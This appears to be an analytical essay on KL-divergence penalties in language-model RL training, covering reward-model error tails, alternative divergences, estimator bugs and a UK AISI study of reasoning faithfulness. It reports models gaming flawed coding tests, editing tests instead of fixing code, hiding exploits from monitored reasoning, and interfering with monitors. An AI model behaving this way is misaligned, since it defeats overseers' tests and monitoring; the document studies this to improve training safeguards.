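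This is good evidence that the penalty would deter that particular exploit, at least with a sizeable coefficient. At β = 0.02, the penalty for writing the sequence every time would be about 27 points. At β = 0.001, it would be 1.3 points, which is less than the gain, although ordinary high-scoring answers would still offer a better trade-off between reward and penalty.

The evidence about reward models in general is weaker. The search covered texts of only 133 tokens and could easily have missed better exploits. A light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that its error is light-tailed.

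Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also trained a small language model to attack a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. With a KL penalty, Skywork's scores for the small model's answers kept rising and developed a heavier upper tail, while a second reward model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell.

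The attack was artificial, because the reward model received token IDs from a different model's vocabulary and never saw the prompt. Also, the heavier tail appeared in the trained attacker's outputs, while the theorem is about the reference model's outputs. Still, a trained policy can find errors that ordinary sampling misses.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

A check that gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure cannot produce heavy-tailed rewards. The average reward can never exceed 1, so catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense is impossible. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for this reason, but note that bounding a reward can introduce other errors. For example, a trading program with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

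Even when the reward is bounded, a policy can exploit its errors while staying close to the reference model in KL divergence. If the reference model uses some exploit with probability p, a policy can use it every time with a KL divergence of only ln(1/p), which is 9.2 nats when p is one in ten thousand.

Suppose this exploit is the only way to pass a test. The best penalised policy then uses it more than 99.99 per cent of the time at β = 0.05 and 69 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. Keeping the rate below 1 per cent requires β of at least 0.22, much higher than in most published recipes for verifiable rewards. If honest solutions also pass and are much more common than the exploit under the reference model, they stay more common at the optimum. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly.

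Even a very small error in a bounded reward can matter. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are ordinary answers that people would accept 90 and 60 per cent of the time, each with a reference probability of 49 per cent. The third is a hack that people would accept 40 per cent of the time, with a reference probability of 2 per cent. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the hack scores only 0.02 above the best answer. The table gives the best penalised policy for several values of β.

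| β | Average reward | Answers people would accept | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | 74% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 86% | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 55% | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 40% | 3.91 |

As the penalty weakens, quality rises and then collapses, as the gold reward did in OpenAI's experiment. A well-chosen β prevents the collapse, but a developer who sees only the reward can't tell which β that is.

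### Chi-squared divergence

Several researchers propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − 1

In the power-law table, the KL divergence fell from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats as the policy relied on rarer errors, while the chi-squared divergence of the same policies rose from 10,000 to 100 million.

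Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show why this is a better match for a learned reward. Suppose a reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers, measured as a root mean square, is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the policy's answers is at most

ε · √(1 + χ²)

The errors can have any shape, and developers can estimate ε by checking a sample of the reference model's answers. No similar bound exists for KL divergence.

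However, the bound is only useful close to the reference model, because the logarithm of 1 + χ² is always at least as large as the KL divergence. OpenAI's final summarisation policies were successful but far outside this range, at 14 and 18 nats from their reference. Even at 14 nats, the bound allows errors at least 1,100 times larger than ε.

Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a training method by changing one line of DPO. They replace the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. If rewards lie within a range R, the best policy can make an answer at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, this cap is about 51, compared with 5 × 10^21 under KL alone.

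They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. A safe one is worth 0.5 and has a reference probability of 50 per cent. Two rare ones are worth 1 and 0. The fourth has most of the remaining probability and is worth 0. The preference data happen to include neither rare answer, and the reward model swaps their values.

Suppose each rare answer has a probability of one in 2,000. At β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 96 per cent of the time. Under the combined penalty, the best policy gives that answer 0.5 per cent of the time and almost always gives the safe one. Raising β to 0.15 cuts the KL policy's rate to 2.6 per cent, so a better coefficient solves most of the problem in this case. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no coefficient makes DPO perform well.

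A chi-squared penalty discourages rare good answers as strongly as rare bad ones. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999. The method is therefore better suited to improving how a capable model chooses among its usual answers than to teaching it something it can hardly do.

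### Comparing situations instead of actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared divergence from a different starting point. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they say reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. If the correlation is ρ, and all gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

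true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²)·χ² ) )

The proxy gain can be at most √χ². With a correlation of 0.9, a policy is guaranteed to improve if it achieves more than 44 per cent of that maximum. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs more than 87 per cent. A developer has to estimate the correlation to use the result, which requires some access to the true reward.

The divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In one of the paper's simulations, a program gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the reference policy when compared action by action, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

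The table shows the true reward in three of the experiments, with each method at its best coefficient. Higher is better, and the glucose figures are in thousands. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the two kinds of comparison are the same.

| Method | Chatbot | Glucose control | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
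| KL, actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared, actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| KL, situations and actions | – | −48.9 | −11.73 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | – | −47.6 | −11.17 |

All of the penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For the chatbot, chi-squared was slightly better than KL, but the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. In the other two tasks, whether the penalty compared situations mattered far more than which divergence it used.

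A cap on the total KL divergence over an episode would also limit this kind of drift, because the situations two policies reach cannot diverge more than their complete histories do. Laidlaw and colleagues used an action penalty that averages over steps, so many small changes can add up.

Zhang and colleagues tested penalties based on Rényi divergences, which are closely related to chi-squared, on heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the original sign, so that the ranking of answers stayed the same but extreme scores became much larger. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but levelled off with Rényi penalties.

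The experiment doesn't fully separate the choice of divergence from the strength of the penalty. Every run used β = 1, and the eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, so a penalty of 1 point per nat has almost no effect. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is also never smaller than the KL divergence, so with the same coefficient its penalty is at least as strong.

Best-of-N sampling avoids catastrophic Goodhart without any penalty because it caps probability ratios. With the power-law reward above, the best of 64 answers scores about 5.4 on average.

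The chi-squared bound also applies outside language models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tightens the bound and uses it to derive a limit that a robot's planning program can check while running.

### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues try to steer training towards policies for which the reward is accurate, instead of limiting how far the policy can move from the reference model. Their first method keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts, using a large reward model instead of people to judge the summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, these resets raised the share of summaries preferred to human-written ones from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. Two of the other three models also improved, and the remaining one stayed at about 82 per cent.

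In theory, resets lead to the same optimal policy as a lower KL coefficient. But when Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of lower coefficients with the 1-billion-parameter model, none matched the resets. The path training takes therefore matters as well as the optimum, which is a problem for any argument about the penalty that considers only the optimum.

They explain the difference by the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the average reward changes when the network's parameters change slightly. Late in each round the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. An exploit may depend on precise details that a small change would spoil, whereas a real skill should survive it. Their second method, gradient regularisation, therefore drops the KL penalty and penalises large gradients directly:

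maximise E[r] − γ·‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

They compared the two penalties on school mathematics problems, with either an exact check or a small AI judge as the reward. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Training | Exact check, 0.5B model | Exact check, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
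|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. With the judge, the smaller model learned to get high scores by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty raised that model's accuracy only slightly, but it prevented most of the larger model's collapse. These results are some of the clearest evidence that the penalty's value depends on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in all four cases.

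The mathematical argument for gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions, such as steering angles, instead of tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularisation could favour an exploit that is insensitive to small changes. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, may have found such a case. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. After two passes through the data, the model scored zero on problems without the loophole, with or without gradient regularisation.

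All of these runs used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. At that strength, the penalty for always using an exploit with a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the reference model is 0.009 points, so the failure is little evidence about how well stronger penalties work. Deng and colleagues had more success with a method that first trains the model briefly on clean examples, then restricts later updates to the main directions in which that training changed the network. The score without the loophole stayed above 0.5. The method requires clean examples, and they have so far tested it on only one model.

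### Measurements that would settle the question

Most tests so far have measured the distribution of rewards, but the theorems depend on the distribution of errors. For a current reward model, researchers could draw a million answers from the reference model, have experts grade several hundred from each range of scores, and see how the gap between score and grade changes as scores rise. If the gap kept widening among the rarest answers, that would suggest the errors have a heavy tail. Researchers could then train an attacker to find overrated answers and report how many points of reward each one gains per nat of KL. Replacing the reference model's usual behaviour with any answer that gains more than β per nat would raise the penalised reward.

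For pass-or-fail checks, the important number is the reference model's ratio of dishonest to honest passes on each problem. Ordinary sampling can measure this ratio for common exploits, and the rare-event methods of Dorman and colleagues might measure it for rarer ones.

Researchers could also repeat OpenAI's experiment with the rewards developers use now, including AI judges, test suites and long agent tasks. They would train from the same starting model with several KL coefficients, including zero, and compare the true results at equal divergence. If all the runs fall on one curve, developers could stop early instead of running a reference model. If the penalised runs do better at the same divergence, the penalty improves the direction of training as well as limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

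## Whether similar token probabilities mean similar behaviour

Even with a good reference model and a fairly accurate reward, the KL penalty is a safeguard only if policies with similar token probabilities behave similarly. Another problem is that many training programs apply a different penalty from the one in the formula.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

Trainers can estimate the divergence from sampled tokens in several ways. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the three common estimators are

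k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½·(ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

The estimator k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL divergence, and k3 is the one GRPO normally uses. Both equal the true divergence when averaged over many samples, while k2 comes close only when the two models are similar. The table shows a policy that can write only two tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
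| Policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| k1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring k3 to k1, which are that k3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that k3's variance can be infinite when the two models differ greatly. Their main complaint is that people choose an estimator by how well it measures the divergence, when its gradient is what matters in training.

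A KL estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log ratios and which tokens the policy samples. Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as in PPO, accounts only for the change in sampling. GRPO instead puts the estimate in the loss, which accounts only for the change in the ratios because the software can't differentiate through sampling. With k1, the effect of the changing ratios averages to zero, so subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise and no penalty.

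Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained language models with four combinations of estimator and placement. The table lists their results alongside each combination's average pull on the log-odds between the tokens in the two-token example. A positive pull brings the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimator | Placement | Pull in the example | Training in *A Comedy of Estimators* |
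|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | 0.22 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| k2 | Loss | 0.22 (correct) | Not tested |
| k3 | Reward | −0.08 | Collapse |
| k3 | Loss | 0.30 | Stable |

With k3 in the reward, token B gets the larger penalty, though the policy has already started to avoid it. Training then makes token B even rarer, so in this example the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model.

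Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that k3 in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference model only by accident. The pull corresponds to the reversed divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) and comes entirely from the term ρ − 1, which averages to zero and is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by ten would make the pull ten times stronger without changing the average estimate.

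Trainers can get the correct gradient by putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which works for k1 and k3 alike. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. These methods assume that the policy trains on text it has just written. For older text, trainers also have to reweight the samples, which GRPO's KL term normally leaves out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected the weighting in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, and their method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics. The method also included a new form of clipping and regular updates to the reference model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the correction.

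### How much the estimator matters

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, then testing them on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored 6.21 per cent higher than k3 in the loss on mathematics and 19.06 per cent higher on science. For Llama, the gains were 15.94 per cent on mathematics and 3.65 per cent on science. These gains are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 50 to 53.1 per cent would be a gain of 6.2 per cent.

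The two models gained most in opposite places, and Shah and colleagues could not explain why putting k1 in the reward worked better. Larger values of β lowered scores with either estimator. On another task, predicting the output of a piece of code, training with no penalty worked best.

The penalty was more useful when the policy had been updated several times since it generated the training text, as often happens in large systems. With delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss.

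Tang and Munos found almost no difference between the correct gradient and k3 in the loss when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001. The two directions of KL divergence are nearly equal when the models are close, so the choice of estimator should matter little there. The choice mattered a great deal when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss reduced it little. Liu and colleagues used a much stronger penalty, with β = 0.5, and found that k2 in the loss held the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did.

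All of these experiments measured accuracy or divergence, and the consequences for safety could be larger. Tang and Munos give the best policy under the reversed penalty:

π_rev(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and earns 1 point, while everything else earns 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the intended penalty uses the exploit about 2 per cent of the time. Under the reversed penalty, it does so about 90 per cent of the time.

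For any β below 1, the best policy under the reversed penalty uses a very rare exploit at a rate of about 1 − β, however rare the exploit was in the reference model. This is because the reversed divergence grows when a policy makes the reference model's usual answers less likely, but hardly changes based on which new answers replace them. A one-in-a-million exploit might never turn up in training, so real policies could stay far from this optimum. Still, a low reference probability doesn't reliably discourage bad behaviour under this version of the penalty, which many open training programs use.

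### One early choice

A correctly implemented KL penalty can be small even when behaviour changes a lot. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test. The reference model starts by editing the program 99 per cent of the time and the test 1 per cent of the time. A policy that always edits the test, and otherwise continues exactly as the reference model would, has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, or about 0.002 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. A second policy that always repairs the program honestly, but writes in a slightly more formal style at 0.02 nats per token, has a divergence of 40 nats over the same length.

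All of the first policy's divergence comes from its opening decision. Once the agent has written that it will change the test, a competent change is the most natural continuation, and the reference model gives it a high probability. Most of the silent teacher's divergence in the Mixtral experiment also came early.

Some implementations weaken the penalty on early choices further. As Tang and Munos explain, a loss that adds up a separate KL term for each token leaves out that token's effect on later ones. If an opening word leads to a passage that the reference model would give very low probability, the loss penalizes the later tokens but not the opening word for leading to them. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included these later effects reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version. They would not help with the agent that edits tests, because its later tokens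 don't diverge from the reference model.

Similar token probabilities guarantee similar behaviour when the total divergence is tiny. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome differs between two models by at most √(KL/2). This bound covers outcomes in the world as well as in the text, provided both models act in the same environment. A total divergence of 0.0002 nats limits the difference to 1 percentage point, and 0.02 nats limits it to 10 points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. OpenAI's summarisation policies had divergences far above that level.

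### The sign-flip bug

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 to continue passages in a cheerful style when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, they write, a reversed reward tends to make a model write gibberish, but their change had reversed the KL penalty as well. The bug therefore trained the model toward negative sentiment, the opposite of what they wanted, while the penalty still kept its writing fluent. This makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole score, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's correct sign.

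The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. With the reward reversed, that text earned the highest scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested letting labellers halt training, much as workers can pull a cord to stop a Toyota production line.

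The penalty kept the text coherent, which was its purpose in that project, and the result was worse than gibberish would have been. However, this was one run with a small model, and no penalty can be expected to correct a reward that is exactly backwards.

### Exploits that the written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of misconduct. Monitoring works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches what the model then does. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that a KL penalty can make reasoning less faithful.

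The Institute's experiments began as an attempt to reproduce a result from Anthropic, which had reported that models trained in flawed coding environments learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways. In March, the Institute trained four open models on programming problems whose tests had known weaknesses. In the instructions, it described the weaknesses and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to exploit the tests at most of the penalty strengths tried, including zero, though a stronger penalty tended to delay this. In a pair of runs with Olmo-3-32B, the model trained with a penalty reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated, while the model trained without one described the exploit before using it.

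Two runs could differ by chance, so the Institute repeated the comparison in June. It chose problems that the model solved less than 2 per cent of the time, gave 4 points for passing the tests, and set β to 0.02 in the runs with a penalty. A second language model judged whether the reasoning matched the final code. The penalty made reasoning less faithful in all three pairs of Olmo runs. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, the share of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70 per cent without a penalty to nearly 100 per cent with one.

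UK AISI's preferred explanation is that the model can carry out these exploits without reasoning about them. If so, the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, but the penalty suppresses sentences that describe the exploit, because the reference model rarely writes about cheating. The exploit itself remains because it earns reward.

The formula for the penalised optimum shows when a policy's reasoning should fail to reveal an exploit. Suppose a reference model openly considers an exploit in one attempt in 10,000 and uses it in half of those attempts. In its other attempts it writes ordinary problem-solving reasoning, but still uses the exploit once in 1,000. About 95 per cent of its exploits then follow innocent-looking reasoning. If the exploit always earns the same reward, an optimal policy that uses it every time keeps that proportion. If the reference model could hardly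 ever carry out the exploit without openly considering it first, the formula would give mostly faithful reasoning.

Several other results fit this explanation. In the unfaithful runs, the reasoning stayed much closer to the reference model than in a run that rewarded faithfulness. When the Institute gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always find the exploits without written reasoning. When a reader of the March results deleted the reasoning from one released model, it still cheated in all 20 samples, although it no longer made a proper attempt at the problem.

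Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. The explanation predicts a drop but doesn't account for the half that remained. A penalty on the code may also affect the reasoning, since the same network writes both. Subtracting half a point for unfaithful reasoning made the reasoning almost entirely faithful. The Institute is unsure whether this is wise, because training against a monitor could teach a model to satisfy the monitor.

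The choice of estimator may also have contributed, though the experiments did not compare estimators. The Institute describes its penalty as similar to GRPO's, and GRPO's usual version pushes hardest to restore tokens that the policy has almost stopped writing. In these runs, many of those tokens would belong to sentences about solving the problem honestly.

### How far the result applies

The Institute calls this a small set of follow-up experiments. The same three exploits worked on every problem, so a model could memorise them, whereas a varied set might force it to reason. Developers of commercial models may also remove environments with such simple flaws, and outsiders don't know which developers use a KL penalty. However, Anthropic's real training environments did contain the weaknesses that the Institute copied.

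The Institute argues that a KL penalty on a model's reasoning counts as training that reasoning, even if no reward is based on it. A company that says it doesn't train its models' reasoning should therefore disclose any such penalty. The same would apply to on-policy distillation, which pulls a student model's reasoning towards a teacher model's.

Models that cheated and described it in their reasoning misbehaved about three times as often on separate tests as models that cheated without describing it. This was also true of the model trained with a KL penalty and a reward for faithfulness, so the absence of a penalty can't be the whole cause. The Institute suggests that a model that reasons about cheating may learn a more general lesson than one that memorises a trick. If so, making reasoning easier to monitor could also make a cheating model misbehave more in other settings.

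That trade-off may not hold generally. In March, misbehaviour on these tests was inconsistent, and most of it occurred in two tests where a model could interfere with a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Another group trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 without a KL penalty on a wider variety of exploitable coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote openly that it would cheat, but neither model showed a broader change in character.

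### Legibility

The best reason to keep a penalty on reasoning is legibility. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether people can read the working, so without some restraint the text may drift into mixed languages or a style nobody can follow. A monitor can do little with such reasoning, even if it is faithful. Penalising divergence from a model of ordinary writing discourages this drift.

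The KL penalty discourages unusual content as well as unusual language. For example, it discourages a legible English sentence about cheating on a test if the reference model would rarely write it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a narrower approach, a separate reward for keeping to one language in reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek also excluded very unlikely tokens when the model generated text and applied the same exclusions when updating it, which helped keep the language consistent. Neither method singles out sentences about cheating, but neither ensures that the reasoning is faithful.

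### Sentences and plans

A commenter on LessWrong argued that the penalty mostly acts on individual sentences. It prevents gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write pages of elegant prose that lead naturally to an outrageous exploit. The Institute's later experiments look much like this, except that the prose often did not mention the exploit.

The argument is right about typical penalties but too strong as a general claim. KL divergence is measured over whole responses, so a plan that the reference model would almost never follow is penalised as much as an equally improbable sentence. The penalty can still be small if each step of the plan is fairly likely under the reference model. For example, if a plan has ten steps and the reference model would take each of them half the time, a policy that always completes the plan has a divergence of 6.9 nats. At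 β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.14 points.

Another writer on the forum was more hopeful, arguing that training that starts from imitation and changes the probabilities of actions gradually should make bizarre solutions rarer, because a model tends to repeat approaches that have already worked. The writer conceded that developers would prefer to limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions. The glucose and pandemic simulations of Laidlaw and colleagues support that preference, since penalties that compared situations worked much better than penalties on actions alone.

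### Measuring distance by outcomes

Researchers could test the assumption by running a policy and its reference model many times on the same simulated office tasks. A program would record each run's actions, for example which files it deleted, which messages it sent and whether it altered a test. The researchers could then compare the difference in outcomes with the total KL divergence between the two models over the text.

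The most informative comparison would use policies with equal KL divergence from the reference model, perhaps one rewarded for a formal style, one for solving problems and one for an exploit. If all three changed outcomes by similar amounts, token probabilities would be a reasonable guide to behaviour. But if the style policy did the same work as the reference model while the exploit policy damaged files, a developer could learn little from the KL divergence without also checking outcomes. Measuring rare outcomes would take many more runs.

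For written reasoning, the Institute's comparison needs a larger model and more varied exploits, including some that the model can carry out only after working through them. If the Institute is right, the penalty should leave the reasoning about those exploits mostly faithful. Researchers should also repeat the runs with k1 in the reward to find out whether the effect comes from KL divergence itself or from GRPO's estimate of it. In each run, they could ask people to follow the reasoning and predict the final code, which would measure legibility and faithfulness on the same text.
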